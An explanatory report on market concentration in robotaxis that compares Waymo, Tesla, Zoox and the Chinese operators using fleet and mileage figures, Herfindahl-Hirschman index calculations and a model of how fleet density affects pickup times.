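# Will one company dominate robotaxis? How a lead in autonomous driving affects market structure

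## What is a robotaxi market, and what would it mean for one firm to take it?

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. The passenger books it on a phone, as with Uber or Lyft, and it drives to the pickup point and then to the destination. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, began charging for rides in Arizona in December 2018, at first with a person aboard who could take over. By early 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas, according to the law review article *Regulating Robotaxis*. Its American rivals include Amazon's Zoox and the carmaker Tesla. In China, the internet company Baidu and the specialist firms Pony.ai and WeRide also run robotaxi services.

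Waymo is well ahead in the United States, and the question is whether such a lead will grow into lasting control of the business. A market is winner-take-all when one firm gets nearly all the sales and keeps them because rivals cannot profitably match it. The first operator in a city has every driverless ride there on its opening day, but a second operator might still arrive a year later and make money. A large share is also weak evidence of lasting control if the firm gained it by operating at a loss, and every robotaxi service was still losing money in late 2025, according to The Economist's *The trillion-dollar robotaxi race* (2025).

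### Why the cars stay inside prepared areas

An automated driving system consists of the sensors, computers and software that drive the car. Every car in a company's fleet carries roughly the same system. Engineers design it for a stated set of conditions (streets, weather and speeds), called its operational design domain. The operator then draws a geofence, a boundary on the map that the car will not cross. Waymo's technology counts as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means its cars need no direct human supervision inside areas approved in advance.

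The boundary exists partly because the software still fails in rare situations. *Regulating Robotaxis* lists a Baidu car that fell into a construction pit and Waymo cars that got stuck on a flooded road in Phoenix. Operators therefore keep staff in remote centres who can suggest a path to a stuck car or talk to its passengers. In late 2023, cars run by Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, needed this help every four to five miles.

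The rest of the reason is local preparation. Before launching, an operator has to map the territory (some firms build detailed three-dimensional maps, while others use fairly basic ones), arrange enough remote assistance, and find places to store, charge, clean and repair the cars. It also needs permission to operate. Two agencies regulate robotaxis in California, while some other states effectively ban them.

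A robotaxi firm has to spend billions of dollars on a driving system that works, and then spend more to enter each city. An operator in ten cities can probably open in an eleventh, but it has no riders there yet, and a rival may get there first.

### Four layers of the business

A robotaxi service needs someone to write the driving software, build the vehicles, run the fleet day to day, and take bookings. A single company can do all four. Zoox writes its own software and builds its own vehicles. Other firms do only one of these jobs. Wayve, a British startup, sells driving software to carmakers, and Avis, the car-rental company, has begun to look after cars for Waymo.

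Waymo buys vehicles from carmakers such as Jaguar, Zeekr and Hyundai and refits them with its sensors and computers. Its arrangements for booking and running the cars differ by city. In early 2026, riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Miami could hail them only on Waymo's app, while riders in Phoenix could use either Waymo's app or Uber's. In Atlanta and Austin, riders could book only through Uber, which also cleaned and repaired the cars and ran the depots. Waymo used the same driving software in all six cities, but in Atlanta and Austin the passengers were Uber's customers.

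A robotaxi operator runs driverless cars for paying passengers, whether or not it wrote the software. A booking app such as Uber or Lyft matches riders with cars, most of which it does not own.

One layer of the robotaxi market can be concentrated while another is competitive. Suppose ten developers supply driverless cars in a city and all rely on the same booking app. Driving is then competitive and booking is a monopoly, so the app can probably keep much of the profit. Now suppose one developer licenses its software to a dozen fleets that compete for riders. Fares may look competitive, but each includes a payment to the same supplier. The personal computer market roughly followed this second pattern. Many firms made the machines, but most depended on Microsoft for operating systems and Intel for processors.

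Uber is trying to bring about the first arrangement. *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* (Singh, 2026) reports that Zoox placed its cars on Uber for the first time in November 2026, joining more than thirty other partners. Under the plan Singh describes, developers compete over the car while Uber controls the passenger, the booking and the payment. A weak point, according to Axios' *Mobility's new Big Three* (2026), is that Uber needs other companies to supply the robotaxis, and still others to clean and charge them.

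Uber's position has some theoretical support. Maryland Smith Research (2026), a University of Maryland publication, summarises work by Tunca and Xu, who compared a platform that connects riders with drivers against a company that owns and operates all its cars. They find that the platform usually has the better revenue potential unless the robotaxi company has very large cost savings. Robotaxi firms did not have such savings in mid-2026, but people expect robotaxis to spread mainly because of large savings on drivers' pay. The finding therefore fits the present market better than a future one in which robotaxis are widespread.

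### Which market?

A market share is a fraction, and a good deal of the disagreement about robotaxis is really about the denominator. There are at least five candidates:

- driverless rides in one city;
- all hired rides in one city, including those with human drivers;
- rides in a whole country;
- rides in the world;
- the supply of driving software to carmakers, fleets and booking apps.

Waymo's market share in San Francisco depends heavily on which rides are counted. *Regulating Robotaxis* cites figures showing that in late 2025 Waymo had 22% of the app-booked rides that began and ended inside the city. Its share of rides with no human driver was close to 100%, because Zoox had only just opened in parts of the city and Tesla's cars there still carried a human monitor.

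The usual way to define a market is to ask where customers would turn if the price went up. A rider in Phoenix cannot switch to a car in Atlanta, so markets for rides are local. That rider can easily switch to a human-driven Uber, so for now the sensible market for judging power over fares is all hired rides in one city. Even that may be too narrow. *Regulating Robotaxis* argues that Uber and Lyft, which form a duopoly in most American cities, cannot abuse their position much because travellers can still take a taxi, a bus or their own car. It also warns that this protection would weaken if robotaxis drove the other ways of travelling out of business. The relevant market could therefore shrink. A firm that provides every driverless ride in a city has little power over fares while most rides have human drivers, but it would gain a great deal if those drivers disappeared.

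The wider markets matter because a firm recovers its engineering costs from all its cities together, so its national or worldwide size affects whether it can afford to continue. Robotaxis are still tiny on that scale. On Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi said driverless cars were making hundreds of thousands of trips a week, against about 300 million trips of all kinds on Uber. Software is a different market, because its buyers are companies and a developer in one country can supply fleets in another, where the rules allow it. Uber, for instance, planned to offer cars driven by Baidu's software and by Wayve's in London.

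To put a number on concentration, economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. Square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Two equal firms score 5,000, five equal firms 2,000 and ten equal firms 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one very large firm and several small ones scores much higher than one with the same number of equal firms.

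If we assume for illustration that Uber and Lyft split the remaining 78% of San Francisco's app-booked rides evenly, the index for those rides is 22² + 39² + 39² = 3,526. For driverless rides alone, it is close to 10,000. National figures can understate local concentration. If three operators each had a third of the country's rides, the national index would be about 3,333, even if each were the only operator in every city it served. The index also describes only a single moment, so two markets can both score 10,000 even if a rival could open next month in one and could never break even in the other.

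### The forces at work

Seven terms cover most of what people mean when they argue about whether one company will dominate robotaxis. The examples use invented numbers.

| Term | Meaning | Taxi example |
|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | Average cost falls as a firm produces more. | Driving software that costs $5 billion adds $5,000 to the cost of each ride over a million rides, and $5 over a billion. |
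| Economies of density | Savings or better service come from having more cars and riders in the same area. | With 500 cars in a district instead of 50, the nearest free car is usually closer, so it drives fewer empty miles to the pickup. |
| Network effect | A service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. | New riders make it worthwhile to add cars nearby, which shortens the wait for existing riders. |
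| Learning from experience | Cost falls or quality rises with everything the firm has done so far. | A fleet that has passed ten thousand roadworks gives its engineers more mistakes to correct than a fleet that has passed a hundred. |
| Sunk cost | A firm cannot recover the spending if it leaves the market. | An operator that leaves Denver can move its cars to another city, but it cannot get back what it spent on advertising in Denver. |
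| Multi-homing | A customer uses several competing services at once. | A rider checks two apps and takes the cheaper car. |
| Natural monopoly | One firm can serve the whole market at lower cost than two or more firms could. | A town whose riders can keep only one depot busy would have to support two half-empty depots if two operators shared it. |

Scale and density can lead to different market outcomes. A firm can spread software costs over every city it serves, so economies of scale favour a firm that is large across a country or the world. The benefits of density are local, so a thousand cars in Phoenix don't shorten the wait for a rider in Atlanta. If density matters more than scale, a small company with many cars in one city could hold that market against a much larger company with only a few cars there.

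The literature uses the term "network effects" loosely. *Regulating Robotaxis* applies it to the reduction in empty miles between rides as trip requests increase. By the definitions above, that is an economy of density, because the saving goes to the operator. It becomes a network effect once riders notice a shorter wait and choose the app because of it. There is room to save, since the article reports that Waymo's cars in San Francisco, one of the densest cities in the country, were driving without a passenger more than 40% of the time.

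Whether any of these forces produces a single winner depends on how soon it runs out as a firm grows. The minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which a firm's costs or service are close to the best attainable. In a city with work for 5,000 robotaxis, there is room for five operators if each needs 1,000 to reach that scale, but only one if each needs 4,000. Multi-homing favours several firms, because a newcomer can win one ride at a time from people who still use the leader. Sunk costs deter new firms from entering, but they also give firms that have already spent the money less reason to leave, so an early set of rivals may be hard to drive out.

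### What people expect to happen

In 2017, several dozen companies were working on self-driving cars. In *Winner-takes-all effects in autonomous cars* (2017), the technology analyst Benedict Evans asked whether network effects would let the top one or two squeeze out the rest, as had happened with operating systems for computers and phones, or whether five or ten could compete indefinitely. He also asked which layers of the industry would give their winners power over the other layers.

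Evans expected sensors and other hardware to become commodities, with large economies of scale in manufacturing but no network effect to tie buyers to one supplier. That prediction has held up fairly well. He predicted that the price of lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances, would fall from $50,000 to a few hundred dollars or less. By late 2025, according to The Economist, American-made units that had once cost $100,000 sold for little more than $1,000. He treated driving, city-wide routing and on-demand ride services as largely independent layers, so in principle a General Motors car could use Waymo's driving unit and get its bookings through Lyft. He thought the winner-take-all effects that could already be analysed were in maps and driving data, but he left open how much data a company would need.

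His essay ends with two extremes. In one, network effects are weak, five or ten companies have a workable system, and carmakers buy autonomy as a component, priced much like anti-lock brakes or airbags. In the other, only Waymo gets it working. The difference would matter greatly to the car industry, because a sole supplier could set whatever business model it liked, as Google did with Android.

Nine years later, neither extreme has come about. The second has not because Zoox and Baidu also carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. As for the first, Uber had signed up nearly every developer it could find, but most of them were still a couple of years behind Waymo in April 2026, according to Axios. Both extremes also concern the supply of driving software. Even with ten good software suppliers, Phoenix might have only one fleet if density favoured a single fleet there.

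Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made the boldest forecast of a single dominant firm. When an investor asked in April 2025 whether robotaxis were a "winner-take-most" market, Musk replied that he saw nobody able to compete with Tesla at present and that it would have "99% market share or something ridiculous" (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). He expected this to change eventually, and he allowed for exceptions if rivals also put millions of cars on the road or regulators blocked Tesla. He argued that a Tesla costs perhaps a fifth to a quarter as much as a Waymo car and that Tesla builds in very high volume. Those are reasons to expect a lead, but the lead would be permanent only if other firms could not get cheap cars too, and Baidu has said that its robotaxi costs less than $30,000 to manufacture, including the driving system.

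On the same call, Musk predicted millions of fully autonomous Teslas in the second half of 2026. By July 2026, he and his executives were answering analysts' questions about a slower-than-expected rollout in what *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (Kirkham and Sriram, 2026) called a more guarded tone. The late start does not refute the forecast, but it gave rivals time to build fleets, and Musk's reasoning depended on rivals not having them.

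In *The Autonomous Taxi Market*, written for the investment firm ARK Invest, Keeney (2016) forecast regional monopolies because training the software takes a "deluge of driving data", which would give an advantage to whoever moved first in an area. But the need for data would lead to *regional* monopolies only if data from one region did little to improve the software's driving in another. Tesla's engineers claimed the opposite on the 2025 call, saying that their driver-assistance software had adapted to China with very little Chinese data, though a human driver was still supervising. Density would be a better reason to expect regional monopolies. ARK's emphasis has since changed. In *Who will win the $10trn war of the robotaxis?*, Winton (2025) grants that Waymo may be ahead but expects Tesla to lead in the end, and names safety and price as the two areas of competition.

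Khosrowshahi predicts that several companies will compete. On the August 2026 call, he argued that driverless cars would follow the path of AI in general, where many people had expected a single foundation model (a large general-purpose AI system) to win but several leading models emerged, along with a growing open-source ecosystem. As evidence, he cited a driving model that the chipmaker Nvidia had just released for download, a British permit for Wayve, and an approval for Zoox to expand.

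The analogy is reasonable for software but not for fleets. As Khosrowshahi himself said, driverless cars are physical, regulated systems that companies have to deploy market by market. He also has an interest in the answer, because Uber gains if many developers need passengers and loses if one developer can do without Uber. He told analysts that he did not want Uber to be "dependent on one partner". In its own layer of the market, by contrast, Uber aims to become "the world's leading commercialization platform for autonomous vehicles".

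## How concentrated are robotaxi markets at the end of 2026?

Across the United States, Waymo drives about seven times as many driverless miles as Tesla, its nearest rival. In Austin, the two drive roughly the same number. Including human-driven rides, Waymo has only about 15% of the market in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. In China and the Gulf, several of the most important cities already have at least two operators.

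### Fleets, cities and miles

Nobody collects figures for every operator, so the latest numbers come from several sources. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gives the size of Waymo's fleet. The size of Tesla's is an estimate by Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that combines riders' sightings with public data, and Kothari reported it on 2 December in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) gives both firms' mileage, and *Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service to Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (Focal News, 2026) gives Zoox's totals. The figures for the Chinese firms come from Pony AI's stock exchange filing, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026); a news report on Pony AI and WeRide, *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (红星资本局, 2026); and, for Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026).

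| Operator | Robotaxis | Where | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 4,000 (October) | 14 or 15 US cities | 3.90 million driverless miles a week (April to June average) |
| Tesla | Over 1,300 (December, outside estimate) | Eight cities in Texas and Florida; the San Francisco Bay Area with supervising drivers | 558,000 driverless miles in its best week |
| Zoox | About 50 (January) | Las Vegas, paid; San Francisco, free | Over 3 million miles and nearly 1 million passengers since it began |
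| Apollo Go | Undisclosed | 30 cities worldwide, including test sites | About 34 million km from July to September, or 1.6 million miles a week |
| Pony.ai | 2,768 (30 September) | Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Shanghai and elsewhere | Income from fares up nearly 400% in a year |
| WeRide | Over 2,300 (31 October) | Guangzhou, Abu Dhabi, Dubai and elsewhere | Fleet up 26% in three months |

Fleet figures are less comparable than they look because registrations and rider logs can give different counts. By late November, Tesla had registered 1,107 of its two-seat Cybercabs in Texas, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). Some of the others may have been waiting to enter service, and some may have been carrying passengers who didn't log them.

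Cities are also hard to count. When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put its total at 14, while *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) put it at 15 by counting San José separately. Apollo Go's 30 cities range from places where it is only testing to places where it sells driverless rides (虎嗅, *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国*, 2026). WeRide's total is more than 60 cities in 13 countries (虎嗅, *小马智行*, 2026). That averages fewer than 40 robotaxis per city, so many of the cities can have only a handful.

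The activity figures measure different things too. Waymo had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles by the end of June. These are miles with no human driver, and they include miles without passengers, which made up nearly half of its California driving in the third quarter. Zoox counts passengers, so two people sharing a car count twice. Baidu's autonomous kilometres probably include testing. Kothari notes that Tesla's announcement of 10 million autonomous miles left unclear whether the total included miles with a supervisor aboard.

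The most reliable count of rides comes from California, where operators must report to the state. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was 50% more than a year earlier, but growth within the year was much slower, and the third-quarter total was 3% below the second's.

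### Waymo against Tesla

In late October 2026, Elon Musk said that Tesla's race with Waymo "was never a real contest". He was replying to a post about a chart of driverless mileage in Austin. In the week ending 18 October, Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles there with no safety monitor aboard. The same chart showed Waymo at 406,000 miles a week.

The two numbers cover periods about four months apart. Tesla publishes its mileage every week, while Waymo publishes a quarter's figures about three months after the quarter ends. As Lambert pointed out, the chart therefore compared Tesla's best week ever with Waymo's average for April to June.

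When both firms are growing, a comparison like this favours the one with the newer data. Waymo's mileage in California rose by 18% between the second and third quarters. If its Austin mileage grew at the same rate, it was driving about 479,000 miles a week there by the autumn, which would put it ahead of Tesla. A single week is also a noisy measure. Tesla's Austin total had jumped by 30% from what must have been about 337,000 miles the week before. It is unclear from these data which firm was ahead in Austin in October, but the two were close.

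Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.90 million miles a week in the second quarter, while Tesla drove 558,000 in its best week. Waymo drove more miles in each of Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles than Tesla did in all its cities combined.

We can calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from these figures if we treat Tesla and Waymo as the whole market. In Austin, Tesla has 438,000 of the 844,000 miles, or 51.9%, and Waymo has 48.1%. Nationally, Waymo has 87.5% and Tesla has 12.5%.

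Austin: 51.9² + 48.1² ≈ 5,000

United States: 87.5² + 12.5² ≈ 7,800

The lowest possible index for a two-firm market is 5,000, so Austin is as unconcentrated as such a market can be. But American antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The mismatch in dates affects the ranking more than the index. Adding 18% to Waymo's mileage puts it first in Austin but leaves the index there at about 5,010. The same adjustment raises the national index to about 8,070. Leaving out Zoox matters even less, since Zoox has driven about as many miles in its whole history as Waymo drives in a week.

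Counting cars instead of miles has a larger effect. Waymo's 4,000 cars and Tesla's 1,300 give shares of about 75% and 25%, and an index of only 6,300. Tesla's share is higher by this measure because its cars drove less, about 430 driverless miles each in its best week, against nearly 1,000 a week for Waymo's. Tesla's fleet had probably grown between that week in October and the count in December, and the count may include cars that had not yet entered service or that run with supervisors in the Bay Area. Miles are probably the better measure of who is serving riders, though they would mislead if one firm's cars drove empty much more than the other's.

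### Counting human drivers

The market that matters for fares still includes human drivers. The research firm YipitData estimates that in June 2026 Waymo had 15% of gross bookings (the total value of rides booked) in San Francisco, 15% in Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. Its recent highs in those cities were 16%, 17% and 19%. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) relays these estimates, which Business Insider published, and warns that they come from an outside firm and are not audited accounts.

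The figure for San Francisco is lower than the 22% that *Regulating Robotaxis* cites for late 2025, but the two measure different things, so the difference doesn't show that Waymo lost share. The 22% covered only rides that began and ended inside the city. YipitData's figure measures money, and the area it covers has changed as Waymo's service has spread. For the same reason, Darth Sahara warns against treating short-term changes in the share as evidence that riders are moving between Waymo and Uber.

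A 15% share for Waymo adds only 15² = 225 points to the index. The rest depends on how Uber and Lyft divide the other 85%. If they split it equally, the index is about 3,840, the lowest possible total with Waymo at 15%. If, for illustration, Uber has 70% of the rides that Waymo doesn't take and Lyft has 30%, the index is 15² + 59.5² + 25.5² ≈ 4,420. Without Waymo, it would be 70² + 30² = 5,800.

So Waymo's arrival has reduced concentration in the wider market. If Waymo kept taking riders from Uber and Lyft in proportion to their size, the index would keep falling until Waymo had about 37% of the market. It would then rise, passing its starting level of 5,800 when Waymo had about 73%.

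### Which cities have a choice of operator

Riders in some American cities can already choose between driverless operators. The table covers only Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, so a city listed with one company may also have a smaller operator.

| Who offers rides with no human driver or monitor aboard | Cities |
|---|---|
| Waymo and Tesla | Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando, Tampa |
| Waymo, with free rides from Zoox | San Francisco |
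| Waymo alone | Los Angeles, Phoenix, Atlanta, Nashville, Denver, San Diego |
| Tesla alone | Fort Worth |
| Zoox alone | Las Vegas |

The list of Tesla's cities comes from Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, written on 19 November. San Antonio is the least certain of them, because *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (IT之家, 2026) does not include it among the seven cities where Tesla carried passengers without a monitor on 3 November. The service there was therefore either very new or of a different kind.

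Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026, days after the federal road safety agency first allowed it to, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). Its San Francisco rides were still free in September, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026). It plans to start commercial service in Los Angeles in 2027, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026). That would give Los Angeles a second paid operator.

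Waymo has few cars in most of the seven shared cities. Herger reproduces Bloomberg's breakdown of Waymo's fleet from the start of September, when it had at least 3,800 cars. More than 1,200 were in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Austin had more than 300, Miami more than 200, Dallas about 100, Houston and Orlando a little over 50 each, and San Antonio and Tampa dozens. Roughly three-quarters of Waymo's cars were therefore in cities where neither Tesla nor Zoox sold driverless rides. Tesla has concentrated on Texas and Florida, where the rules are lighter.

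Two operators in the same city don't always compete for the same passengers. In September, Waymo covered only about 50 square miles in each of Dallas and Houston, so people outside those areas couldn't choose it.

### China and the Gulf

No company in China has an obvious national lead like Waymo's in the US. Pony.ai and WeRide have fleets of similar size, and Baidu, the third big operator, doesn't publish its fleet size. Without that figure, it isn't possible to calculate a concentration index like the American one, but the pattern in individual cities is clear enough.

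In Guangzhou, Pony.ai serves a continuous area of more than 1,000 square kilometres. WeRide covers all of two central districts, Tianhe and Haizhu, and the core of a third, Huangpu. Huxiu (虎嗅) notes that the two firms' busiest areas overlap. Shenzhen has both Pony.ai and Apollo Go, whose driverless orders there rose by about 170% in the third quarter. But Pony.ai reports that it is the only company selling fully driverless rides at the city's Bao'an airport. An airport can be a valuable source of trips, so a single permit can give one firm a small monopoly within a city that several firms share.

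The same Chinese companies compete in the Gulf. Gasgoo, a Chinese car-industry news service, reported in November 2025 that Apollo Go and a local company, AutoGo, were expanding a fully driverless fleet in Abu Dhabi, where WeRide also runs cars. Apollo Go doubled its Dubai fleet in the third quarter of 2026. WeRide aimed to cover the centres of Abu Dhabi and Dubai by the end of the year.

A fleet count can be a poor guide to where a company earns its revenue. WeRide has about 600 vehicles in the Middle East and more than 2,300 robotaxis in total, yet over 90% of its robotaxi revenue in the third quarter came from outside China, according to 红星资本局. If all 600 are robotaxis, about a quarter of the fleet accounts for most of that revenue. Differences in fares are probably part of the reason, but sales of vehicles and services to partners could also contribute. Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue explicitly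 includes revenue from cars it delivers to partners for joint fleets, so it doesn't measure rides alone.

By a rough count of cars, the robotaxi market is far less concentrated worldwide than in the United States. Waymo, Pony.ai, WeRide and Tesla have about 10,400 robotaxis between them, and their shares give a concentration index of roughly 2,850. Including Baidu would lower the index unless Baidu had more than about 8,000 cars.

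### How quickly the picture can change

These numbers go out of date quickly. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of service in five markets within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), about a sixth of the area it had served at the start of September. It reportedly wanted 8,000 vehicles by the end of the year, twice as many as it had in October (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

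The index could fall sharply within a year if Tesla grew much faster than Waymo. Tesla started in June 2025 with ten or twelve supervised cars, and its fleet has since doubled about every two and a half months. Suppose its driverless mileage now doubled every three months from 558,000 a week, while Waymo's grew by 18% a quarter from an autumn level of 4.6 million. After a year, each would be driving about 8.9 million miles a week, and the national index would have fallen from 8,070 to 5,000. This example shows how sensitive the index is to growth rates. It is not a forecast, because doubling is much easier from a dozen cars than from a thousand, and Waymo's own plans imply growth well above 18% a quarter.

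A company's position can also collapse without any sign in earlier market shares. Apollo Go began selling fully driverless rides in Wuhan in August 2022, and three years later Baidu said each car there was covering its direct running costs. At the end of March 2026, many of the cars stopped abnormally, and the service stopped taking paid orders across the city. 虎嗅 reports that in November Apollo Go was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return.

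A snapshot is better evidence about whether rivals can enter. In Austin, Tesla went from a dozen supervised cars to rough parity with Waymo in about sixteen months, so Waymo's presence did not keep Tesla out. But Tesla is unusually rich for an entrant and builds its own cars, so a smaller firm might have failed.

It is harder to tell whether two operators can both stay in a market. The most encouraging evidence comes from Guangzhou, where Pony.ai and WeRide each report that their cars earn more than they cost to run. But companies calculate this differently, and Pony.ai's figure excludes head-office research and the cost of opening new cities. Both companies lost money overall in the third quarter.

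While cars are scarce, market shares are also weak evidence of what riders prefer. If more people want driverless rides than the cars can carry, each operator fills its cars, and its share depends mainly on how many it has built and where it is allowed to run them. Cars may already be less scarce in California, where Waymo's mileage rose by 18% in the third quarter while its rides fell by 3%, although an interruption to its freeway service may explain part of that. Market shares in Austin and Guangzhou will be much better evidence of riders' preferences once riders can get a car from either operator whenever they want one, because the operator with the smaller fleet will then have to attract enough riders to cover its costs.

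## How much better is the service of a large fleet than that of a small one in the same city?

A fleet with four times as many idle cars in the same area can reach a rider in half the time. A smaller fleet can match that wait by keeping a larger fraction of its cars idle, but this raises the cost of each ride. The disadvantage is large where rides are sparse but shrinks as they become more plentiful. In New York in 2019, the second-largest ride-hailing app had about a third as many rides as the largest, but its riders waited only about 20 seconds longer.

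### How pickup time depends on idle cars

Suppose idle cars stand at random points across a city, with an average of d cars per square mile, and the operator always sends the nearest one. The nearest car is more than r miles away only if a circle of radius r around the rider contains no idle car. That circle has an area of πr², so it contains πdr² cars on average. For randomly placed points, the chance that it contains none is:

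P(nearest car is farther than r) = e^(−πdr²)

Integrating this probability over all distances gives the mean straight-line distance to the nearest car:

mean distance = ∫₀^∞ e^(−πdr²) dr = 0.5 / √d

Pickup time is the distance divided by the car's speed. The table applies the formula to a city of 100 square miles where cars average 15 miles an hour.

| Idle cars | Idle cars per square mile | Mean distance to the nearest | Mean pickup time |
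|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 1 mile | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 miles | 2 minutes |
| 400 | 4 | 0.25 miles | 1 minute |
| 1,600 | 16 | 0.125 miles | 30 seconds |

The square root appears because a city is two-dimensional. A circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area, so a fleet needs four times as many cars to have one waiting inside it.

Returns therefore diminish quickly. Going from 25 idle cars to 100 saves two minutes, or 1.6 seconds per added car. Going from 100 to 400 saves 0.2 seconds per added car, and going from 400 to 1,600 saves 0.025 seconds per added car.

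Cars have to follow streets. On a grid, the points within a given driving distance form a diamond instead of a circle, and the 0.5 in the formula becomes about 0.63. Pickups then take 25% longer for fleets of any size, so a fleet with four times as many idle cars still reaches riders in half the time.

The idea is much older than robotaxis. In 1972, the transport economist Herbert Mohring pointed out that when more people use a bus route, the operator can run buses more often, which shortens the wait for everyone. Richard Arnott made a similar argument about dispatched taxis in *Taxi Travel Should Be Subsidized* (1996). Idle taxis keep waits short, but a fare that covers only the cost of one more ride does not pay for them. *Strategic Dispatching Equilibrium under Competition in Multi-Regional Ride-Hailing Markets* (Chen and Geroliminis, 2026) still models waiting times with the inverse square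 root and cites Arnott for it.

### What a small fleet pays for a short wait

Suppose a leader and a rival both want to offer two-minute pickups across those 100 square miles. Each needs 100 idle cars, however many passengers it has. If the leader also has 400 cars carrying passengers and the rival has 100, the leader's utilisation is 80% (400 of 500 cars) and the rival's is 50% (100 of 200). For every hour with a passenger aboard, the rival pays for 2 car-hours, 60% more than the leader's 1.25.

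This example leaves out the cars on their way to pickups. If rides last 15 minutes, the leader carries 1,600 passengers an hour and has another 53 cars driving to pickups, while the rival has 13. Counting these cars reduces the rival's disadvantage slightly, to 54%. Rush hours reduce it further. Both fleets must own enough cars for the busiest hour, so at quiet times even the leader has more idle cars than it needs for quick pickups. Charging and cleaning also take cars from both fleets out of service. But random swings in demand are larger relative to a small fleet, so the rival may need proportionally more spare cars.

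A more important omission is that the rival doesn't have to match the leader's wait. With 25 idle cars instead of 100, it would have four-minute pickups and nearly the leader's utilisation. Whether this is worthwhile for the rival depends on how much riders dislike waiting. *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium* (Rosaia, 2024) estimates this from New Yorkers' choices between two ride-hailing apps. Riders valued an hour of waiting at between $31 in the Bronx and about $46 in Midtown Manhattan. At $40 an hour, avoiding the two extra minutes is worth $1.33 to a rider.

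We can use that figure to work out the best number of idle cars. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of a robotaxi's time costs $20. An hour of driving to pickups then costs $60, because a car and a rider are both losing time. With N idle cars and Q rides an hour, the mean pickup takes 1/(3√N) hours, so the hourly cost of idling, pickups and waiting is:

cost = 20N + 20Q/√N

This is lowest when N = (Q/2)^(2/3), and the cost per ride is then about $37.80 divided by the cube root of Q.

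At 400 rides an hour, the rival does best with 34 idle cars and a pickup time of 3.4 minutes. The leader, at 1,600 rides an hour, does best with 86 idle cars and 2.2 minutes. The cost per ride is $5.13 for the rival and $3.23 for the leader, a difference of $1.90. The difference would be $3.75 if both kept 100 idle cars, so the rival can roughly halve its disadvantage by accepting a somewhat longer wait. About 84 cents of the $1.90 is the discount the rival would have to offer to make up for the extra minute and a quarter of waiting, and the rest is the cost of its less productive cars.

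### New York's two big apps

New York is a good test because two apps of very different sizes served the same streets. Rosaia collected data from mid-May to mid-July 2019. Every few seconds, a program sent each app a request, as a customer's phone would, from every point on a dense grid covering Manhattan and much of Brooklyn, Queens and the Bronx. The replies gave the fare, the expected wait and the recent movements of the eight nearest idle drivers. From these replies, Rosaia traced about 37 million spells of idle time and matched them with the city's public trip records.

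The study doesn't name the two apps, but their shares of 75% and 25% match those of Uber and Lyft. The table gives averages, with counts per square kilometre.

| | Larger app | Smaller app |
|---|---|---|
| Rides per hour | 59.9 | 21.0 |
| Drivers waiting for a request | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| Drivers on the way to a pickup | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Drivers with a passenger | 16.6 | 5.8 |
| Utilisation | 56% | 46% |
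| Wait | 3.4 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| Fare | $19.40 | $19.50 |

The smaller app had 35% as many rides as the larger one but 58% as many idle drivers, roughly as the theory predicts. It offered almost the same wait and the same fare, but with lower utilisation. Its drivers worked about 22% more hours for each hour with a passenger than the larger app's drivers did.

However, both apps paid drivers about $12.50 a trip. The smaller app's drivers therefore probably bore much of the cost of its lower utilisation, since they spent more of their time unpaid. A robotaxi operator can't pass this cost on to drivers, so a utilisation gap that Lyft could tolerate might be more serious for a small driverless fleet.

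The formula for pickup time predicts the length of waits less accurately. The larger app had about 25 idle drivers per square mile, which at 15 miles an hour implies a mean pickup time of 24 seconds. The actual mean was more than eight times as long. Slow traffic, detours and the time drivers take to respond probably explain much of the gap. Traffic can even outweigh the density of drivers. The larger app had over five times as many idle drivers per square mile in Midtown as in Queens, yet Midtown riders waited longer.

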